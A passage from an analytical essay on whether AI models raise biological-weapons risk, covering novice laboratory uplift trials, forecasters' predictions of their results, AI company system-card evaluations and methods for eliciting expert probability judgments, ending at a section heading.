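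SecureBio has an obvious interest in defending such tests, but it concedes much of this. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* describes the link between scores and potential harm as "poorly understood". SecureBio defends written tests mainly because they can help rule out danger and are cheap to repeat on each new model. Developing one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a good laboratory trial.

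A low score on this test is stronger evidence that a model is safe than a high score is that it is dangerous. Once o3 had matched the top virologists, its score was no longer evidence of safety, but it did not show that o3 was dangerous either. A low score can also mislead, because a determined user may get better work out of a model than the testers did. SecureBio adds that wrongly declaring a model safe would do much more harm than a false alarm.

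Todd's review also gives the sceptics some support. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, though many of them badly underestimated its test scores. Those scores rose much faster than AI's visible effects on the economy, and the same might happen in biology. But SecureBio notes that programmers adopted AI agents very suddenly once the agents became good enough for many real tasks. Nobody knows whether laboratory work has a similar threshold, or what score would correspond to it.

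The estimates also did not rise as the 2025 forecasts implied they should. The median expert had said that the risk would be 1.5% if AI matched the virologists by early 2026, and AI did so a year early. Yet Parry and colleagues still found a median of 0.3% in late 2025. They asked different people about a slightly different event, so this doesn't show that anyone abandoned a forecast, and conditional forecasts are hard to check in any case. But people may plausibly have decided, after seeing AI pass the test, that passing it mattered less than they had thought.

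SecureBio wants researchers to compare written tests with laboratory trials to find out how well test scores predict success in the laboratory. Researchers would record where a model's advice helped or misled a novice during a trial, then use written tests to check whether newer models avoid the same mistakes. If scores did track laboratory success, developers could use the results of a few expensive trials to interpret many cheap tests.

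## Who predicted the laboratory trial of novices more accurately?

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that tests what AI can do in biology, ran a trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to attempt basic laboratory tasks. About half could use language models, and the rest had only the internet. The Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results before seeing them.

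Superforecasters predicted how many novices would succeed much more accurately than virologists did. The virologists predicted the most success, although many people would expect them to stress how hard the work is. But they were about as accurate as the superforecasters on how much the models would improve a novice's chances, and more accurate by one measure.

### 156 hours in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the trial's participants were undergraduates and that none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main methods. They could spend up to 156 hours in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Staff gave them goals and low-risk materials but no instructions, so they had to work out what to do and which materials to use. One group could also consult the latest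 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The scientists who assessed the work did not know who had used a model. Vogel, who had criticised the NSABB's review of the H5N1 papers, was one of the trial's advisers.

The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was whether a participant completed all three "core" tasks. Five of the 76 people with only the internet did so, as did four of the 77 with AI models.

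| Outcome | Internet only | With models | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Core task 1 | 55% | 69% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Core task 2 | 18% | 16% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Core task 3 | 12% | 18% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Warm-up task | 78% | 82% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Additional task | 7% | 10% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

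Every interval includes zero, so none of these differences is statistically significant. The clearest sign of a benefit was on core task 1. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 80% of those with models completed it, compared with 63% of those without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues did not adjust for multiple comparisons, which makes a chance finding more likely.

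The group with models did better on two of the three core tasks, but fewer of its members completed all three. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants can change the main result. Two more finishers would have put the group with models ahead.

At the success rates it found, the trial was also too small to be good evidence against a modest benefit from the models. Its planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and they recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large. At the internet-only group's actual success rate, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is still good evidence against a very large benefit.

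Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. It estimated that people with language models were 1.32 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with a 95% interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The direct comparison gives a ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The two results are easy to confuse because Active Site's summary reports the 5% and 7% success rates and then gives the interval from the combined model as its best estimate.

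### What each group predicted

The institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Across all 77, the median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. Most respondents overestimated how well the novices would do and greatly overestimated how much the models would help them.

Parry and colleagues report that the median superforecaster predicted 8% for the internet-only group and 16% for the group with models. The median virologist predicted 30% and 40%. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

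These differences are large, but the groups are small and the formal tests are weak. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05. When Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else, the p-value was 0.18 for the internet-only forecasts and 0.065 for the forecasts with models. When they compared the superforecasters with all the experts, the corresponding p-values were 0.73 and 0.24. The tests may understate the differences because they compare averages, which a few extreme answers can distort, while the headline figures are medians.

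Parry and colleagues also used a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing random samples from the answers and recalculating the medians. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters gave the lowest forecasts for both groups of novices, biosecurity experts the next lowest and virologists the highest. They call this ordering robust, which seems too strong because up to a quarter of the samples did not reproduce it.

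Better evidence comes from the list of the most accurate forecasters. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both precise and correct. The top 15 were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts, with no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of finding none of the 17 virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. The researchers admit that the cut-off at 15 was arbitrary and that they tried others, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker. It still suggests that the virologists' poor showing was not just bad luck.

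### Levels, gaps and ratios

The group that did best depends on which number the forecasts are meant to get right.

| | Internet only | With models | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' medians | 8% | 16% | 8 | 2.0 |
| Virologists' medians | 30% | 40% | 10 | 1.3 |
| Trial's planners | 19% | 40% | 22 | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.8 |

Superforecasters predicted each group's results more accurately than virologists did. Their forecasts were less than two points too high for the internet-only group and 11 points too high for the group with models, while the virologists' forecasts were 23 and 35 points too high.

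Superforecasters predicted the models' effect only slightly more accurately than virologists did. Their medians imply that models would add 8 percentage points, and the virologists' imply 10. Both figures are above the trial's 95% interval, so both groups probably overestimated the effect. But the interval is 17 points wide, so the two-point difference between the forecasts means very little.

Virologists more accurately predicted the ratio of success rates with and without models. Their medians imply that a novice with models would be 1.3 times as likely to succeed as one without, compared with twice as likely for the superforecasters. Hong and colleagues estimated a ratio of 1.32 from all the tasks together. The virologists' close match is partly luck, since the interval around that estimate also includes the superforecasters' ratio.

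The gap or ratio between the published medians also doesn't show how much help the typical virologist expected the models to give. For example, three virologists might predict 10%, 30% and 60% for the internet-only group and, in the same order, 40%, 35% and 90% for the group with models. Their medians are 30% and 40%, a gap of ten points, yet two of the three expected a gap of 30 points.

The superforecasters' medians imply that if 1,000 novices attempted the same tasks, about 80 would succeed without models and 160 with them. The virologists' medians imply 300 and 400. The superforecasters' figures are much better for estimating how many people could already do the work. But a decision about whether to restrict AI depends mainly on how many extra people it enables, and neither group forecast that well.

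Absolute success rates deserve more weight than they usually get in arguments about uplift. Righetti, a senior author on the trial, writes for METR that people had disagreed sharply about what novices could do without AI, and that the trial provided a baseline. If 30% of novices could do such work with a search engine, there would be a much smaller barrier for AI to remove.

### Why virologists expected so much

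The virologists' forecast of 30% for the internet-only group fits the idea that experts forget how hard a skill was to learn. The trial's planners also underestimated the difficulty. Hong and colleagues say the tasks were considerably harder for novices than expert advice and pilot tests had suggested.

But forgetting does not explain which tasks the planners misjudged. They assumed that 53% of the internet-only group would succeed at core task 1, 58.5% at core task 2 and 42% at core task 3. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. The planners were almost exactly right about core task 1, which depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Hong and colleagues describe success on that task as much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with their own planning figure.

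Some of the difficulty elsewhere came before any hands-on work. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the notebooks and chat transcripts for core task 2. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the group with models as choosing the right materials. According to the notebooks, only 29 were using a combination of materials and a method that could have worked by their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice. A virologist might choose materials and methods almost automatically, and so never count the choice as an obstacle.

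Virologists also overrated the novices who had no models, so bad advice from models cannot fully explain their error. They may have been thinking of the beginners they usually meet. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue from about 60 years of combined laboratory experience that novices can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and that thousands of students compete each year to engineer biological systems. Most of those people chose biology and had teachers, whereas the novices in the trial had nobody to ask and only half came from biological fields.

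Jia and colleagues also distinguish manual techniques from the ability to diagnose unfamiliar failures, which they think takes years to learn. Someone thinking of the techniques could reasonably have forecast a high success rate, and would have been right about core task 1. But to complete all three tasks, a novice also had to work out what had gone wrong and fix it without help, in the equivalent of about four weeks of full-time work.

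Dropouts explain very little of the error. The main results include 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions, and experts might not have allowed for them. Excluding them raises the internet-only success rate only from 6.6% to 7.8%, still far below 30%.

Superforecasters may have done better without knowing more about laboratories. A forecaster who expects most beginners to fail at difficult work, and most new tools to help less than people hope, would have come close to the result. The same caution had led superforecasters to forecast AI's test scores poorly. All 12 questions in this survey were about one trial, so the answers cannot show whether superforecasters understood the novices or were habitually cautious in a way that happened to match the result.

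Research on other forecasts gives that habit some support. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) compared predictions with results in 100 projects and found that forecasters overestimate treatment effects on average, and that expertise in a field does not make them more accurate. More confident forecasters tended to be less accurate. Those projects were in social science, where a specialist may have less of an advantage than in a laboratory. Researchers describe a large trial on the Social Science Prediction Platform that will test the value of subject expertise in forecasting biomedical research.

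The novices misjudged the models too. Between week two and week eight, people in the internet-only group became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people who had models became less convinced that the models helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

### From 0.3% to 0.2%

Before the results came out, everyone in the survey had also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Three months later, after hearing the results, 65 of the 77 answered again. Their median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

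Of the 65 people, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. These counts are more reliable than the medians, because Parry and colleagues give the original median for all 77 people as 0.3% in their main text but 0.2% in a footnote.

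A drop of a third could be reasonable, even though the success rate with models was 5% and the median forecast had been 27%. Suppose a forecaster attributes 0.2 percentage points of her 0.3% estimate to laboratory accidents and trained attackers, and the other 0.1 to novices using AI. Even if the trial convinced her that novices posed no danger, her estimate would fall only to 0.2%. The trial also tested novices using models from mid-2025, while the forecast was for 2028.

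Other answers in the survey also suggest that respondents saw novices' skill as only part of the risk. When Parry and colleagues asked them to suppose that a later trial found novices five times as likely to succeed with models (25%) as without (5%), their median estimate of the risk roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

Forecasters' accuracy about the trial was only loosely related to their beliefs about an outbreak. The 15 most accurate forecasters started with a median outbreak forecast of 0.18%, somewhat below everyone else's, and ended at 0.10%. But they disagreed widely with each other, and the middle half of their original forecasts ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a range of more than 70-fold.

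The range of risk estimates across the whole survey narrowed substantially after people saw the results. Months of argument in the 2022 tournament had changed few minds, so this is an encouraging sign that evidence can reduce disagreement when discussion does not. However, people also saw one another's forecasts, and the effect of those is hard to separate from the effect of the results. A forecaster who moves towards the group narrows the range even if she has learned nothing about the risk. Twelve people also did not answer again, and if they held unusual views, their absence alone would have narrowed the range.

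The same people's forecasts for a repeat of the trial agreed more closely than the evidence justified. For a trial of the same size in 2026 with newer models, their median forecast was that 7% of the group with models would complete the core tasks, and the middle half of the answers ran only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77 people, five successes is the only result in that range. Even if the true success rate were exactly 7%, a repeat would produce five successes less than one time in five.

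They expected only 11% by 2030. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the mistakes that had misled novices in 2025, and that they handled badly written questions better. If these improvements carry over to the laboratory, most of the forecasts could be too low.

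## Which disagreements about AI and biology has evidence settled?

Forecasters lowered their estimates of the risk after a single trial of novices, but much of the disagreement about AI and biology concerns other questions. Sceptics have said that language models provide no more information than a search engine. Worried researchers have often assumed that high test scores carry over to laboratory work. Some people on both sides expect trained scientists to gain more from AI than novices do. Every forecast of an attack also includes a guess about whether anyone able to carry one out would want to.

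Experiments have shown that the claim about search engines is wrong. They have narrowed the disagreements about laboratory work and training, but none has measured motive.

### More than a search engine

The argument began in 2023 with a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which small groups of students with no scientific training used chatbots. The organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous pathogens widely accessible. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* points out that they had not checked what the students could have found online without a chatbot.

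RAND and OpenAI compared people who had a language model and the internet with people who had only the internet. RAND divided 45 people with varying knowledge of biology and language models into groups. OpenAI's study, published in January 2024, tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. People with a model did not score significantly higher in either study. Also in January 2024, a US commission on biotechnology concluded that language models gave no new information "beyond what is already available on the internet".

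Neither study could rule out a modest benefit, which a small trial can easily miss. They were also not fully independent, since Gryphon Scientific took part in both. But they were the best evidence available in 2024, and a sceptic could fairly cite them.

Two years later, the results were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests. Some could use several leading models from mid-2025, while the others had only the internet and had to avoid AI summaries in search results. Novices with models got about 17% of the answers right, and those without got about 5%.

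The figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as 4.16 times more accurate and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) repeats that description. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so an accuracy of 5% means odds of about 0.053. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 0.22, which is an accuracy of 18%, so accuracy rose by a factor of about three and a half. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87, and even the low end is a substantial benefit.

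The results for the shorter written tests come from only ten people, because the other 47 novices typically did one long coding task each. The ten alternated between working with and without models, which reduces the effect of differences in ability, but ten is still a small sample. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they averaged 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, compared with 22% for virologists. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

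The models made no difference in one set of tasks, for which the organisers had given all the novices the most relevant scientific paper. Novices with only the internet scored 58%, compared with 53% for those with models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper removed the models' main advantage, which was finding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the participants' instructions contained an omission.

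If they are right, the commission's statement could be true and models could still help novices. Everything a model tells a novice may already be on the internet, but without a model the novice has to find it, see why it matters and apply it. Novices with only the internet got about 19 answers in 20 wrong.

Better models are probably the main reason the results changed between 2024 and 2026, but the studies also measured different things. RAND scored whole plans, while Zhang and colleagues mostly scored answers to set questions and gave people several models at once. Unless someone repeats the 2024 studies with newer models, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. Anthropic's later trials used written plans and also found a benefit, so the choice of task cannot be the whole explanation.

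The novices also failed to use much of the help available. On two of the tests, models alone scored 49% and 61%, while novices using models scored 25% and 42%. People could therefore get more out of the same models by learning when to trust them.

### From the screen to the bench

The novices in the Active Site trial also used models from mid-2025, which made no detectable difference to how many of them completed the core laboratory tasks. The trial's combined analysis was compatible with effects from a moderate drop in success to an increase of about 2.5 times. If the novices in Zhang's study started from an accuracy of 5%, that study's interval corresponds to an increase of 2.4 to 5.3 times. The two ranges barely overlap, although the people and tasks were different. With models of that generation, a large gain on tests probably translated into a much smaller gain in laboratory work.

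The only other public laboratory result for novices in this debate comes from a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted a harmless three-day procedure common in biological research. Five had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet.

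| | Internet only | With o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Completed day one | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Completed day two | 1 of the remaining 4 | 3 of 5 |
| Completed day three | 1 of 1 | 3 of 3 |

Three people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one person without it. If the model had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about 26% of the time. Even if the true success rates were as far apart as 20% and 60%, a trial would need more than 20 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

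The results after a second attempt are harder to use. Romero-Severson and colleagues report that three of the five people without the model eventually succeeded, but they also say that the second attempt added only one success, for a total of two. Specialists had helped participants who got stuck, so the second attempts would not isolate the model's effect even if the counts agreed.

The researchers' laboratory observations are more useful than the totals. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could process video and sound, and its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to solve that problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. Neither problem would show up in a test score. Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on how models help or hinder people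 rather than on statistical significance. That is sensible for a study of ten people, but a government that wants to know how many more novices could succeed still needs a larger trial.

AI systems may also help with laboratory work without making a novice more skilful. Chan and colleagues describe three validation experiments in which a model's instructions successfully directed a laboratory robot, and a project in which junior researchers completed gene-editing experiments with help from AI agents. These experiments show that AI advice can lead to physical results when a machine or a trained person does the handling. They don't show how much the AI added, because that would require a comparison with people working without it.

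The laboratory evidence is also ageing. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues still relied on Active Site's randomised laboratory trial, and no public trial appears to have tested novices at the bench with models from 2026. The conclusion that test scores carry over poorly to laboratory work therefore applies to models from mid-2025. It could be wrong for newer ones, particularly since some of the novices' difficulties came from bad advice rather than poor manual skill.

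### Do trained people gain most?

Testing whether trained people gain more from an AI model than novices do requires comparing both groups with and without the model. OpenAI's 2024 study came close to this design, although its less experienced participants were students who had taken some biology. On a ten-point accuracy scale, biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than biologists without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. This fits the claim that trained people gain more, but neither difference was statistically significant.

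The Active Site trial is weak evidence for the opposite. Hong and colleagues estimated that novices with more biology experience benefited less from the models than those with less experience, with a ratio of 0.68, but the 95% interval ran from 0.34 to 1.36, so the effect could have gone in either direction. None of the participants had much laboratory experience, so the trial provides no evidence about professional biologists.

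The answer also depends on how one measures the gain. Suppose virologists using a model scored 43.8% on the virology test, the same as o3 did alone. Their score would rise by about 22 percentage points, almost the same as the 23 points that novices gained in Zhang's study. But the virologists' score would only double, while the novices' rose more than fivefold, and the virologists would still be well ahead. A government should look at the novices' gain if it is worried about how many people could attempt an attack, and at how good the virologists become if it is worried about the most capable attackers.

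Anthropic has published the most detailed recent trials with trained people, in its system cards, which report what each model can do and what risks it poses. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates, but no background in biological weapons or defence, to write a detailed protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders then looked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail.

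| Group | People or runs | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than six biologists who had only the internet, which is good evidence that AI helps trained people with written work. Differences between the models are less certain. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more errors than those with the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because the groups were small or because the earlier participants had four days, rather than three, to complete their 16 hours of work.

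The protocols were still a long way from working. Anthropic would have regarded an average below 1.8 critical errors as notable, and even the best protocol had two. A protocol with four critical errors fails, as does one with seven, unless somebody notices and corrects the errors during the work. A written exercise can't show how often people would do that.

Anthropic also had more than a dozen experts test Mythos Preview and rate its usefulness from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Several experts independently said it helped most where the user knew least. One of them warned that this might be an illusion, because people find it harder to recognise mistakes outside their own field. If so, experts' impressions are poor evidence about who gains most.

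Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a more direct comparison of specialists and generalists, in a defensive exercise. Five teams, each pairing biologists with people skilled in using language models, planned how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease, and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

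Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise concluded that the generalists had largely made up for their lack of expertise. That is plausible, but every team had the model, so the exercise can't show whether the generalists would have done nearly as well as the specialists without it. Five teams are also too few to detect anything but a large difference. The specialists did notice a technical trade-off that the model had missed, and in Anthropic's wider tests users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors.

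The newest results are for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the model's system card. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce, without the model, the reports that participants wrote with it, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. In two exercises with 16 participants each, 13 people in one and 14 in the other said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. A team of specialists wrote the highest-rated report, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

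The estimates of time saved are judgments rather than measurements. Participants' own opinions deserve even less weight, since the novices in the Active Site trial also misjudged the models. The feasibility scores are probably the better guide, and they suggest that the model speeds up research much more than it improves the final plan. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 stays below Anthropic's higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that this kind of testing would give advance warning of a sudden improvement.

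These results show what the model can do for someone with few restrictions, not what it will do for the public. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Most people can use only Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. All of these trials tested Claude, so the results may not hold for other companies' models.

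Trained people do gain from AI, at least when planning and writing, but nobody has shown that they gain the most. Chan and colleagues suspect that people with a basic university education in biology may benefit more than complete novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers. They expect well-equipped state programmes to gain relatively less because they are already capable, but note that even a small improvement could matter more there. Both ideas are reasonable, and a laboratory trial that included biology graduates and experienced researchers could test them.

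### Wanting to attack

Uplift trials cannot show whether capable people would want to cause an epidemic. Participants work on harmless tasks or imaginary scenarios because researchers asked them to, so their behavior doesn't show what they would do with a real opportunity. Even a trial proving that AI makes every biologist ten times as capable would not change the estimate of how many biologists want to cause harm.

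*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, whose lead author is Aidan Peppin of the AI company Cohere, pointed out in December 2024 that an attack requires an intention, an idea, information, a working pathogen and a way to release it. The studies available at the time covered little beyond information, and Peppin and his co-authors knew of no experiment that connected the information a model provides to the later steps. They wanted researchers to study the whole sequence and pay more attention to AI tools built specifically for biology.

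Part of their critique is out of date. They wrote that information from the models of the time did not meaningfully increase an attacker's ability to plan, compared with the internet. For written work, that conclusion clearly no longer holds with newer models. They were right that laboratory evidence was missing, and the Los Alamos and Active Site studies have since begun to supply it, though neither provides evidence about attackers' intentions.

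The historical record does little to settle how likely an attack is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* cites estimates that about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and materials for one. If that number is right and none of them attacked in ten years, that would be 300,000 person-years without an attack. By the 3/n rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory infections, this would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to 1 in 100,000 per person per year. The top of that range would mean an attack about every three years, or three a year if AI raised the number of capable people to 300,000 and the rate per person stayed the same.

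People who gain the skills for a biological attack from AI might not turn violent at the same rate as today's experts. Today's experts spent years in training, and most have careers and colleagues who would notice odd behaviour. Someone who learned the skills from a model in a few months might have neither. But most of the newly capable people would be students and hobbyists with no wish to harm anyone. The danger depends more on whether the few people who already want to attack become able to than on whether today's experts turn violent. Surveys of biologists cannot show how many people already want to attack.

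The misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 are closer to direct evidence, but they do not reveal motive either. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic as saying that scientists had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The headline of Leong (2026), *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, goes further than Anthropic did by describing actual attempts to build weapons.

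### Who changed their mind?

The clearest changes have been in AI companies' public assessments of their own models. OpenAI found no significant benefit from GPT-4 in 2024, but by April 2025 it thought its models were approaching the point where they could substantially raise the risk. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview would give limited help to groups that could not already develop new kinds of weapon, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up groups that could. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It still placed the model below its threshold for help with new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

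Each assessment was of a different model, so these are not quite admissions of error. Peppin and his co-authors also have little to retract, because they had not ruled out danger from later models. The expert who told 80,000 Hours that anything a model could say was already on Google spoke anonymously, so outsiders cannot check whether that person still thinks so.

The survey by Parry and colleagues is the clearest record of individuals changing their minds, because the same people gave estimates before and after the Active Site results.

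| Claim | Outcome | Deciding evidence, or what is missing | Public changes of position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models know no more than a search engine | Settled: wrong for written work | Novices with models got about 17% of answers right, against 5% with the internet alone | OpenAI and Anthropic grew more concerned as their models improved |
| Test scores carry over to the laboratory | Narrowed: much of the gain was lost with mid-2025 models | A large laboratory trial with 2026 models | After the Active Site trial, more survey respondents lowered their estimates of outbreak risk than raised them |
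| Trained people gain most | Narrowed: they gain on written work, but perhaps not most | A laboratory trial that includes both novices and experienced biologists | Anthropic became less sure that its models give skilled groups only limited help |
| Capable people would want to attack | Open | Evidence about motive, which uplift trials cannot supply | Unclear |

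## How should expert judgments about frontier models be collected?

Uplift trials cannot show how many people want to cause an epidemic, and developers release new frontier models faster than anyone can test them in a laboratory. Governments and AI companies therefore still rely on expert judgment, and the answers they get depend partly on how they ask the questions.

Organizations often collect expert judgments simply by holding a meeting. *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes one held in Washington in June 2025, with more than 50 people from universities, industry and government. They broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk and that testing was falling behind. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and had tested models from 2022. That warning is useful, but the findings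 mostly record what "several" or "many" participants thought, so nobody can later check how likely any of them considered an epidemic.

Elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probability judgments from people. It is slow and expensive, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, adds that few experts know both AI and the field in which it might cause harm. Some procedures make better use of the available experts, though none removes the shortage.

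### Delphi rounds

A Delphi study, such as the 2015 bioweapons survey, lets experts revise their anonymous answers after reading one another's. The organiser may run several rounds before combining the final answers. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists the method's core principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction.

Collecting estimates anonymously makes it easier for experts to disagree with a famous colleague or a funder. Imperiale admitted that before the NSABB voted on the H5N1 papers, it had occurred to him that he might offend the NIH.

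Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts research the question and answer alone, discuss their differences, and then answer alone again. The organiser averages the second answers, so the experts don't have to agree. The discussion is mainly to find out whether they read the question differently or know different facts. Murray and colleagues also ask for a range around each estimate, which shows whether an expert who says 1% would be surprised by 5%.

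Organisers of Delphi surveys should publish the first-round estimates beside the last, because people move towards a group's answer without learning anything new. Critics say that Delphi hides disagreement, and *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a medical study, says that it forces experts to agree. The study's claim is too strong, since the answers in the 2015 survey still ranged from 1% to 100%.

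Delphi also does little to correct mistakes that the whole panel shares. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure or a much-discussed theoretical danger. If all the panellists have read the same coverage, another round will only make them more confident.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke's Classical Model tests experts before using their judgments. Organisers ask target questions, which they care about but cannot answer from data, and calibration questions from the same field, whose answers they know or soon will. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* describes the ideal calibration question as one whose answer nobody knows at the time but everyone can learn later.

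For every question, each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The low and high values are usually set so that she sees a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Her performance on the calibration questions determines how much weight her answers to the target questions get.

Suppose an expert answers 20 calibration questions, giving a low, middle and high value for each. If her ranges are right, about one true answer should fall below her low value, nine between low and middle, nine between middle and high, and one above high. If five fall in each place instead, her accuracy score is about 0.00014, because a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 7,000 times. Her answers will then get very little weight.

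An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, so the method also rewards narrow ones. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* explains that the score for narrowness changes slowly, and that even a twofold difference is very noticeable. Accuracy scores can differ by a factor of thousands, so in practice they mostly determine the weights.

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, reviewed 33 uses between 2006 and 2015 of Cooke's method, which weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. Fewer than a third of the individual experts were statistically accurate, which should worry any official who relies on one adviser. Weighted panels were more accurate and more informative than panels in which everyone counted equally. Cooke is not a neutral judge of his own method, but *Respectability looming for expert judgment*, published in Resources,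 reports that weighting also did better across 62 studies in a stricter test, in which researchers set the weights with some of the calibration questions and checked them on the rest.

The method can give a few experts almost all the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 calibration questions and then estimated how likely various patients were to die within 30 days. Two of the nine received 93% of the weight. Both were surgical residents, who are still in training, and their estimates were lower than the average. Weighting everyone equally gave risks of 20.7% to 62.7% for the different patients, while the performance-weighted estimates ranged from 11.9% to 50.8%. Selecting experts by seniority would have excluded those two residents, though with only 14 questions, their better calibration scores may have been partly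 luck.

The 12 questions that Parry and colleagues asked about the Active Site trial would have served as calibration questions, because no respondent knew the results. But weighting respondents by their accuracy on them would probably have changed the estimate of outbreak risk very little, since the most accurate forecasters' median was only somewhat below everyone else's.

Twelve questions about one trial also provide less evidence than 12 separate tests would, since someone who overrated the novices would have missed many of them for the same reason. A better set would cover the whole problem and might include a model's score on a test due next spring, the result of a laboratory trial still under way, and next year's count of reported laboratory infections. The virologist and the AI researcher would probably do well on different questions, which is a reason to ask them about different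 things.

### A question for each specialist

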